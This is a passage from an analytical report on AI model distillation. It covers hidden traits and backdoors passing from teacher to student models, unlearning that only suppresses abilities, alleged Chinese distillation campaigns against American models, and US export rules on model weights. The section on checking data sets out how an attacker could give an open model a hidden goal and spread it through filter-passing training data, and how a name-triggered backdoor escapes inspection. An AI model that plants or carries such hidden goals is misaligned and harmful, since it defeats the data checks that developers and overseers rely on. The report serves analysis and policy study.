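| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
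| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row had more successes than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't strictly require a shared origin. But the medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, which were the large majority in the third and sixth rows. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students got worse at predicting ordinary text. A few results were still large, with a maximum gain of 61.1 points between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

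Soft distillation supported the rule much less. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the student picked up more of the preference from the unrelated teacher than from one built on its own base model. However, the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" at every position, even when the word never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer. Almost none remained between a teacher with 160 million weights and a Pythia student with 410 million.

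Brockers and colleagues found another exception in digit networks. The teacher and student could have different internal layers, or even different designs, as long as their final layers were compatible. Language models that companies train separately would not normally meet that condition.

Ordinary prose can carry a preference between unrelated models more easily than numbers can. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a bias towards a country such as the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions. Filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country, but students from other model families still picked up the bias. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the wording, and human readers and AI judges could often identify them. These cases are therefore failures of filtering, and better inspection could catch some of them.

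### Checking data before it crosses a border

The best-known cases of distillation across borders involve unrelated models. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Chinese Qwen model on answers from Google's Gemini. Because the two models had different origins, hidden traits were unlikely to pass strongly from one to the other. The explicit content of the answers was a much larger concern.

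The risk is higher when both sides build on the same open-weight model. A company in one country might fine-tune a Qwen model and sell the text it writes to a company in another country that is fine-tuning the same Qwen model. Neither has to send the other any weights, because both already have them. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science how an attacker could exploit this deliberately by giving an open model a hidden goal, using it to write useful training data, and publishing the data for anyone who fine-tunes the same base. Reading the data would not be enough to catch this, since a list of numbers in the right format can pass any filter for meaning.

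An inspector would also need to know which model generated the data and which model will train on it. The most direct test is to train a student from the intended base and compare it with a control. Feng and colleagues' results show that this test has to use the buyer's training method and the full amount of data, or it may find nothing. Even then, it could miss a backdoor. In the French example, an inspector who never included a woman's name in a prompt would have seen a normal student.

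Other methods work from the data itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes one that searches for a written prompt reflecting the hidden trait. It recovered such prompts from sets of preferred and rejected answers that researchers had selected to carry a trait. The traits included some that pass between different models.

### Abilities that a teacher no longer shows

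Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability from a finished model by training it to fail at the relevant tasks, which researchers call unlearning. Usually this only suppresses the ability. The model stops showing it, but a little fine-tuning brings it back. An ability is absent if the model has to learn it almost from scratch.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models can give nearly identical outputs and still differ in this respect. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the ability to remove, and trained a second model on the English alone. They then trained two students, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages. Both students matched them almost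 perfectly.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, and recorded the fastest recovery. The student that started as the bilingual model regained Korean quickly. The one that started from random weights was about as slow as the model that had never seen Korean. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

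A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose one part of a network computes a product, *h*(*x*), and a later weight *g* controls whether the result reaches the output:

$$y = g \cdot h(x)$$

Unlearning can set *g* to zero and leave *h* untouched. The output is then zero whatever *h* computes, so nobody can tell from the outputs, however many they collect, that the multiplication is still there. Anyone with the weight file can restore it by adjusting *g*. A student that starts from random weights has no *h* and would not learn one from the teacher's outputs. In a real model, suppression is spread over many weights and is less tidy.

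A developer who wants to remove an ability doesn't usually have a model that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the ability with three existing unlearning methods, then distilled each suppressed model into a student with random starting weights. The students were much harder to retrain in the ability than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained without the unwanted data. A student's resistance depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the best method left its teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. Another method left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the resulting student was less resistant.

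Training a new student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They shrank its weights and mixed in random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is the noise, *β* sets its strength and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher *α* made the ability harder to restore and lengthened the repair. At the strongest settings, the model resisted restoration as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels on only 0.01% of the pre-training data. The compute figure counts only training steps, however, and leaves out the work of running the teacher. By the usual estimate, a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the compute for each step, which would bring the total to between 80% and 107%, though the saving in labelling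 would remain.

The most realistic test used Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and questions relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The damage-and-repair method slowed relearning in every configuration tested, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training.

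The suppressed model's weight file is therefore riskier to release abroad than the model's behaviour suggests, while the model's outputs carry little information about the ability it has stopped showing. The risk also depends on the receiver's own model. The most resistant students in these experiments started from random weights, but a company that buys outputs will usually use them to train a model it already has, and any dangerous knowledge in that model's weights may survive the training.

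## What the distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026 moved

Chinese companies and researchers have made the largest known use of the outputs route, by training on text from American models. Anthropic, three US agencies, a think tank and Reuters all published evidence about this in 2026. There is strong evidence that a great deal of text left American servers, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' skill came from that text.

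### What each investigation counted

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (requests and their answers), made through about 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the company was still collecting data. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

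Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the limits on chip exports that it says distillation undermines. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google had reported similar activity by Chinese firms, and that all three companies considered it a breach of contract under their terms of service.

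The three companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax mostly sought coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot sought these too, along with data analysis, computer vision and help with agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek asked for reasoning and for answers to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship. It also gave Claude a marking scheme and had it score answers, so that the scores could guide another model's reinforcement learning. A score may be only a few tokens long, so the amount of text is a poor guide to its value.

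*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the think tank SCSP, combines these figures with a later Anthropic disclosure of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Anthropic attributed those exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The total is at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP makes clear that these are Anthropic's allegations, so its total is not an independent count.

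The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI covers more American providers and adds two Chinese companies, StepFun and Z.AI. For each company, the agencies list the American models it used and the skills it wanted. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents written by Chinese institutions. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.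 In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used plans from GPT-4o to help train a smaller model to divide programming work among several agents.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

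Documents like these are the strongest evidence that Chinese models were trained on the outputs of American models, because the people who did the training describe it. But the examples are research projects and smaller models, so they don't show what went into the companies' best products.

### DeepSeek's dates

According to the agencies, DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed:

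| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never sold models under those names. It released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025.

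Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of the mismatch. Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists two that the US government tested: R1-0528, released in May 2025, and V3.1, released in August. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for either. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after both, and well after the middle of 2025, so either the agencies' dates are wrong or their list mixes several periods.

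The advisory is therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. The reasoning models OpenAI sold then were versions of o1, which is not on the agencies' list. Just Security quotes a separate disclosure by OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. That disclosure supports the charge that DeepSeek collected outputs, but does not show how much R1 gained from them.

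### How the text compares with a training set

Anthropic counted exchanges and the agencies gave only a rough number of tokens, so the size of the datasets is a matter of estimation. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests something closer to 1,000. Applied to Anthropic's counts, the two assumptions give very different totals:

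| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 288–720 billion |

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. Even the highest estimate of the American model outputs Moonshot obtained is about 0.5% of that. Outputs on this scale can't have supplied most of a model's general knowledge.

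Fine-tuning datasets are a better comparison than pre-training datasets, because developers mostly use another model's outputs in fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset had 20 billion tokens. Moonshot took between one-sixth and four times that amount, and Alibaba took between 1.5 and 36 times. Lambert thinks the amounts taken by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

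He may be too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's share. By his own estimate of tokens per exchange, it could approach the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to train six smaller models to reason, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 examples. But those student models were far weaker than their teachers, while DeepSeek's best model was already strong and so had less to gain from Claude's outputs.

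The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The Claude text that Anthropic found would add only about $56,000, though the data could be worth far more than its price. That is the price of 3.75 billion tokens at $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic's usual rate for its Sonnet models.

Anthropic counted only the activity it detected on Claude, so the true totals could be larger. But its counts could also overstate the amount of training text, because companies throw away bad answers and use some exchanges only for grading or for writing new tasks.

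### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Six days after the release, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The agencies repeated the charge in September, writing that Moonshot had taken "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

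Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July, so his company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his joke that this was "Guinness World Record stuff". But Fable 5 was available to some users earlier, and it had led the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, since 9 June, 37 days before K3's release. The US government had temporarily restricted exports of Fable, so 1 July may be when general access resumed.

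Thirty-seven days is still far too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, but it is long enough to fine-tune one. The difficulty is where fine-tuning comes in the process. Diogenes and Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, summarise Moonshot's technical report, which describes three stages after pre-training:

1. Fine-tune the model on example answers.
2. Use reinforcement learning to make nine specialist versions, which differ in subject area and in how long they reason.
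3. Combine the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation.

Moonshot would most naturally have used text from Fable in the first stage, and would then have had to complete the other two in what remained of the 37 days. The third stage normally needs the teacher's probabilities, which Anthropic does not supply, so Claude is unlikely to have been a teacher there. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher on K3. He also thinks using it to grade answers during reinforcement learning would have cost too much and helped too little.

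Older Claude models are a more plausible source. The agencies list five of them for Moonshot, and Anthropic had found Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges months before Fable came out. The agencies' list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, so not every entry shows that Moonshot broke a provider's rules.

### How K3 performs on different tasks

In independent tests, K3 was close to the best American models on some tasks and far behind on others. The table includes results from Artificial Analysis, from a public code ranking reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies.

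| Task | K3 | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages (rating from human votes) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Office work with many files (rating) | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| Professional tasks (rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 (Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis index of many skills | 57 | 60 (Fable 5) |
| Attacking a simulated company network (average step reached, out of 32) | 17 | 28.5 (most capable US models) |
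| Taking control of a program through a known flaw (out of 41) | 0 | 20 (most capable US models) |

On the usual scale for such ratings, K3's 48-point lead in web pages means that people would prefer its work about 57% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) puts it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the office work, where the previous Kimi model scored only 816. Artificial Analysis also found that K3 came first on a test of automating tasks across business software. One of K3's weak points was hard mathematics. The Decoder reports that it scored about 39% on the most difficult part of FrontierMath and describes it as far behind. K3 answered factual questions correctly more often than its predecessor (46% compared with 33%), but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

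Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) states that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* reports that K3 scored 44 on a revised version of the Artificial Analysis index, while a newer Anthropic model scored 51.

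This uneven profile is roughly what distillation would produce. K3 is strongest at coding, office work and using software tools, which are close to the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot sought from Claude. It is weak at writing cyberattacks, and the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI turned those safeguards off to measure what the models could do, but Moonshot, as an ordinary customer, would have found it much harder to collect answers about cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results.

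Other facts don't fit this explanation well. K3 is also behind in hard mathematics, even though American companies don't block it and the agencies list mathematics among the skills Moonshot distilled. On the cyber tests, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model, and it completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. K3 does well at the skills customers pay for, so any company would have worked hard on them with or without Claude.

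### What Moonshot's own research explains

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with K2's 1 trillion, and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, compared with 32 billion. If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3 needed about 3.3 times as much compute. Moonshot also reports getting about 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of compute. Together, these would be equivalent to training K2 with about eight times the compute, which by itself should produce a much better model.

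Much of the efficiency gain comes from design changes that Moonshot has published and other developers can test. One reduces the memory and computing needed for long inputs, and another lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier ones. But Moonshot also credits "refined training and data recipes", and some of that data could have come from Claude. At launch, the company had not disclosed its training datasets, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The published research shows that Moonshot had ways to improve its model besides using data from Claude, but not how much each one contributed.

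### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak, because a company may go to great trouble to collect data it could do without if the data saves it some money or a few months.

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, and counted distillation as one factor along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

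*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the agencies. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, argues that these outputs mainly give a model a good start. In Beren's view, the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where the hard part is building varied tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. Beren cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero as proof that a company can do without examples from a teacher model, and adds that American companies pay human experts to write out their reasoning and that China has plenty of experts it could pay too. By this account, Chinese companies copy models because it is cheaper than the alternatives.

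Starting with distillation can still help a lot, though. Javaheri and colleagues got their best results by distilling first and then using reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero doesn't show how long the extra work would take. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives another reason to suspect that Chinese companies depend on others' work. It argues that companies with less computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than rivals with more. But they can copy published methods as well as outputs, so this only partly supports the agencies.

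The timing of China's progress doesn't closely match that of the reported campaigns. SCSP reproduces a chart from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9, though the agencies allege that several companies were distilling heavily that year. In a later comparison, K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5. These figures are approximate, and a company may need months to turn outputs into a model. SCSP warns that the narrowing gap doesn't show what caused it and acknowledges that Chinese engineering has improved.

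Chinese officials responded at a meeting with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitment. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't tell companies to distil American models. A commentary from Fudan University describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls driven by unease about China's progress. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

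### Evidence that could settle the question

Moonshot could measure the effect directly by training K3 twice from the same pre-trained model, once with the American outputs and once without, but it has little reason to publish the result. Because K2's weights are public, outsiders could run a smaller version by fine-tuning K2 on a similar quantity of Claude's answers and seeing how much of the later Kimi models' improvement that reproduces. They would need Anthropic's permission, and they would probably use the data less skilfully than Moonshot.

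American companies could also release more of what they know. If Anthropic published the dates and subjects of Moonshot's requests, researchers could check whether K3 improved most on those subjects. They would need to compare those improvements with K3's progress on similar tasks that Moonshot was also working on but had not put to Claude. Without that comparison, the test would show only that Moonshot focused on the same subjects in its requests to Claude and in its own work on K3.

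Traces of Claude in a model's answers are easier to find but prove less. Some Chinese models have called themselves Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they were trained on Claude's text. Planted answers, like the canaries that Meeus and colleagues used, could give stronger proof. Either kind of trace can show that a company used Claude's outputs, but even if a model has many traces, most of its ability could still come from the company's own training.

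A successful cutoff would be the clearest test of whether distillation is the core of these companies' work. If it is, their progress should slow sharply and stay slow. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* instead predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than large ones that have data from their own products. A fair test would have to last longer than one model's development, because the companies can keep training on answers they have already saved. They could also switch to open-weight teacher models, which no American provider can cut off.

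## When US export law controls a weight file

American AI companies treat distillation as a breach of contract. Whether a company breaks the law by sending a model out of the United States depends on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. From January 2025 to November 2026, these regulations included a control specifically for weight files, but BIS never enforced it.

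### Items, exports and published information

The regulations apply to three kinds of item. Commodities are physical goods, such as chips. Software means programs. Technology means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item, whether in a drawing, a manual or an engineer's spoken advice. BIS puts the more sensitive items on the Commerce Control List, each under a short code. Most other items can leave the country without a licence, but they may need one if they are going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or are intended for a forbidden use such as making chemical weapons.

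An export is a shipment or electronic transfer of an item out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export too, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A German company that forwards a controlled American design to Brazil is re-exporting it, and US rules still apply.

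A deemed export happens inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China. The same rule covers source code, the form of a program that people can read, but not the compiled program that a computer runs.

Published information and software are mostly outside the regulations. An item counts as published if the public can get it, for example from an open website or a library, and is free to pass it on. The regulations still cover some published encryption software and published files for making guns. Most open-weight models count as published, but a model that anyone can download might not if its developer forbids sharing it.

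### Classification 4E091

The control on weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. The rule classified weights under the code 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Because BIS treated weights as technology rather than software, the deemed export rules could apply to them. BIS exempted employees of companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, so an American AI company would not have needed a licence for its foreign staff.

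The rule's full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), applied the control to any model whose training took 10²⁶ or more operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. It also explained how to count them. A model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations to process one token and another 4*N* to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes

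$$C = 6ND$$

operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, or just over a third of the threshold.

BIS used the number of training operations as a proxy for a model's capability, and wrote that it would consider better metrics if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models below it were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little.

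One of the control's two exemptions covered published weights, on the grounds that open models were weaker than the best closed ones and useful to small companies and safety researchers. No open-weight model was then known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The other exemption was for closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. The official descriptions of this exemption don't match the rule's legal text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) described it as a comparison of ability, but the legal text exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than someone would need, with the best published methods, to match the best open model. Suppose a company used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model that was worse than an open model trained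 with only 10²⁵. The closed model would be exempt under the announcement's description but controlled under the legal text.

Under the legal text, the threshold could rise above 10²⁶ if open models took enough compute to train, but it could not fall again if training later took less. A developer in any country could have raised the American threshold by publishing a large and capable enough model.

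### Which countries could receive controlled weights

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls tiers. How it treated an export depended on both where the weights were going and where the company receiving them had its headquarters.

| Headquarters of the receiving company | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| United States or 18 allies, including the UK, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed in those countries. No licence needed in most others if the storage site met security conditions |
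| Most other countries | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and Macau | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it |

The middle group got much better treatment than the last group for chips, but little better for weights. BIS would presume against granting a licence to any company based outside the allied group, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The middle group's advantage was that American and allied companies could keep weights in those countries and serve customers from there without a licence, which they could not do in China or Russia.

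The security conditions appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of much of the rule. If a connection was fast enough to carry off the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so the limit would be about 127 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the 17 gigabytes of text that DeepSeek used to train its student models could get out in a day and a half, so the conditions would have protected the weight file much better than the model's abilities.

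### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and training abroad

Fine-tuning counted towards the threshold. A model pre-trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would have become controlled after another 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. Collecting and cleaning the training data did not count.

Someone who fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private also had an exemption, provided the extra training was small. The legal text set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a larger reference figure, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gave the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, and the discrepancy seems to be a drafting error.

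The rule's provisions on synthetic data covered much of distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the exporter also had to add all the operations used to train it. Fine-tuned versions of one teacher counted as the same teacher, and exporters did not have to count any operation twice.

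This test would have been hard to apply. The owner of a student model usually doesn't know how much computing went into a closed teacher, because companies rarely publish the figure. The text also used the word "generated" for the data it covered, which clearly includes a model's written answers but may not include the probabilities a teacher assigns to human writing, or the scores that DeepSeek had Claude give to other answers.

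The rule covered a model trained abroad if the model was above the threshold and its developer trained it on advanced chips that were themselves subject to the regulations. These included many chips made outside the United States with American technology. A company in Dubai that trained such a model on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to India. Fine-tuning the model or storing its weights at lower precision would not have exempted it.

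BIS also asked cloud companies to watch for foreign customers who trained large models on rented American computers. The training was not an export, but downloading the finished weights abroad would be. According to AGORA's copy, the cloud company should ask whether the customer plans to do this, and should apply for a licence or warn the customer that one is needed.

### Three models and a fourth

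Training a closed model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so US export law controls the weights unless an open model has already raised the threshold. An American company that trained such a model could send the weights to its own data centre in Britain without a licence, but would need one to send them to a customer based in India.

If a second company trains a model of the same size on the same amount of text and publishes the weights, it needs no licence. A Chinese company could then fine-tune the model on up to about five trillion more tokens and still export the result without a licence.

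The third model has 30 billion weights and is a student of the first. Its developer pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens of human writing, then fine-tunes it on 4.3 billion tokens of worked solutions from the closed model, the amount that DeepSeek used. Training takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in total, a thirty-seventh of the threshold. The teacher's text makes up 0.03% of the training data, far below 10%, so the teacher's operations don't count toward the threshold.

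A student of the same size could still be controlled if what it learned from the teacher was mostly ordinary. Suppose the developer replaces 3 trillion of the 15 trillion pre-training tokens with text from the closed teacher model. That text makes up 20% of the tokens, so the exporter must add 6 × 10²⁴ operations for generating it and 1.2 × 10²⁶ for training the teacher.

| Model | Operations counted | Result |
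|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |
| Open-weight model of equal size | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Exempt |
| Student with 4.3 billion tokens from the closed model | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Not controlled |
| Student with 3 trillion tokens from the closed model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |

The uncontrolled student may well be the better of the two at hard problems. DeepSeek's student of similar size came close to its teacher in competition mathematics after training on a dataset this large. To cross the 10% line, the developer in this example would have to add about 1.7 trillion tokens from the teacher, which would cost $25 million at $15 per million tokens. The highest estimate of what Alibaba took from Claude is 720 billion tokens, less than half that many tokens. A developer could also avoid the test by using an already published dataset.

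Lowering the 10% share would catch more students, but also harmless ones. A model that learned from a closed teacher only how to write polite emails would inherit the teacher's full count, just as one that learned to write cyberattacks would.

The threshold can also miss a strong model that relied little on distillation. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations, counting only the weights K3 uses for each token. That is a tenth of the threshold, yet K3 came close to Claude Fable 5. The control would not have applied to K3's weights anyway, because they are public, but it also would not have restricted the export of a closed model built in the United States with the same methods.

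### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. In May 2026, GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

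BIS had tried to complete the process earlier that year. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). So for about eighteen months, a company that exported controlled weights without a licence was breaking a rule that was still in force but that BIS had promised not to enforce.

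A new rule ended this control on 19 November 2026 by deleting 4E091, along with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule kept some provisions on chips. The official announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only access to chips and servers and doesn't mention weights. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it is already law while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027.

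No entry on the Commerce Control List now names model weights, but unpublished weights are still subject to the general rules on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and forbidden uses. In a policy statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that Americans may need a licence for support they know could help train a model for a Chinese company. Jenner & Block says the accompanying policy on chips is aimed at models that could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports, as it did in June 2026.

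### Models trained on controlled technical data

The Diffusion Rule considered how much computation was used to train a model, but not what the training data was about. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 500 confidential manuals for making a jet-engine part, and the manuals are controlled technology. Sending the manuals to China would require a licence, but it is less clear whether sending the fine-tuned weights would.

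BIS does not appear to have published guidance on this. The same problem arises with military technical data, which comes under separate State Department regulations.

One argument for control is that the regulations define technology as information in any form. Fine-tuning on a small set of manuals usually involves the kind of repetition that leads to memorisation, and the receiver of the weights can run the model and ask it how to make the part. The regulations' treatment of encryption also supports control. A company can send properly encrypted technology through foreign servers without exporting it, but it needs permission to give the key to someone who could not lawfully receive the technology. On this argument, control depends on whether the receiver can get at the information, and anyone with a weight file has what they need to try.

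Under a note on encryption technology in the control list, technical assistance that "incorporates, or otherwise draws upon" American technology also counts as releasing that technology. A model that explains a manufacturing step it learned from the manuals arguably gives such assistance. But the note applies only to encryption, and it describes the model's answers better than it describes the weight file.

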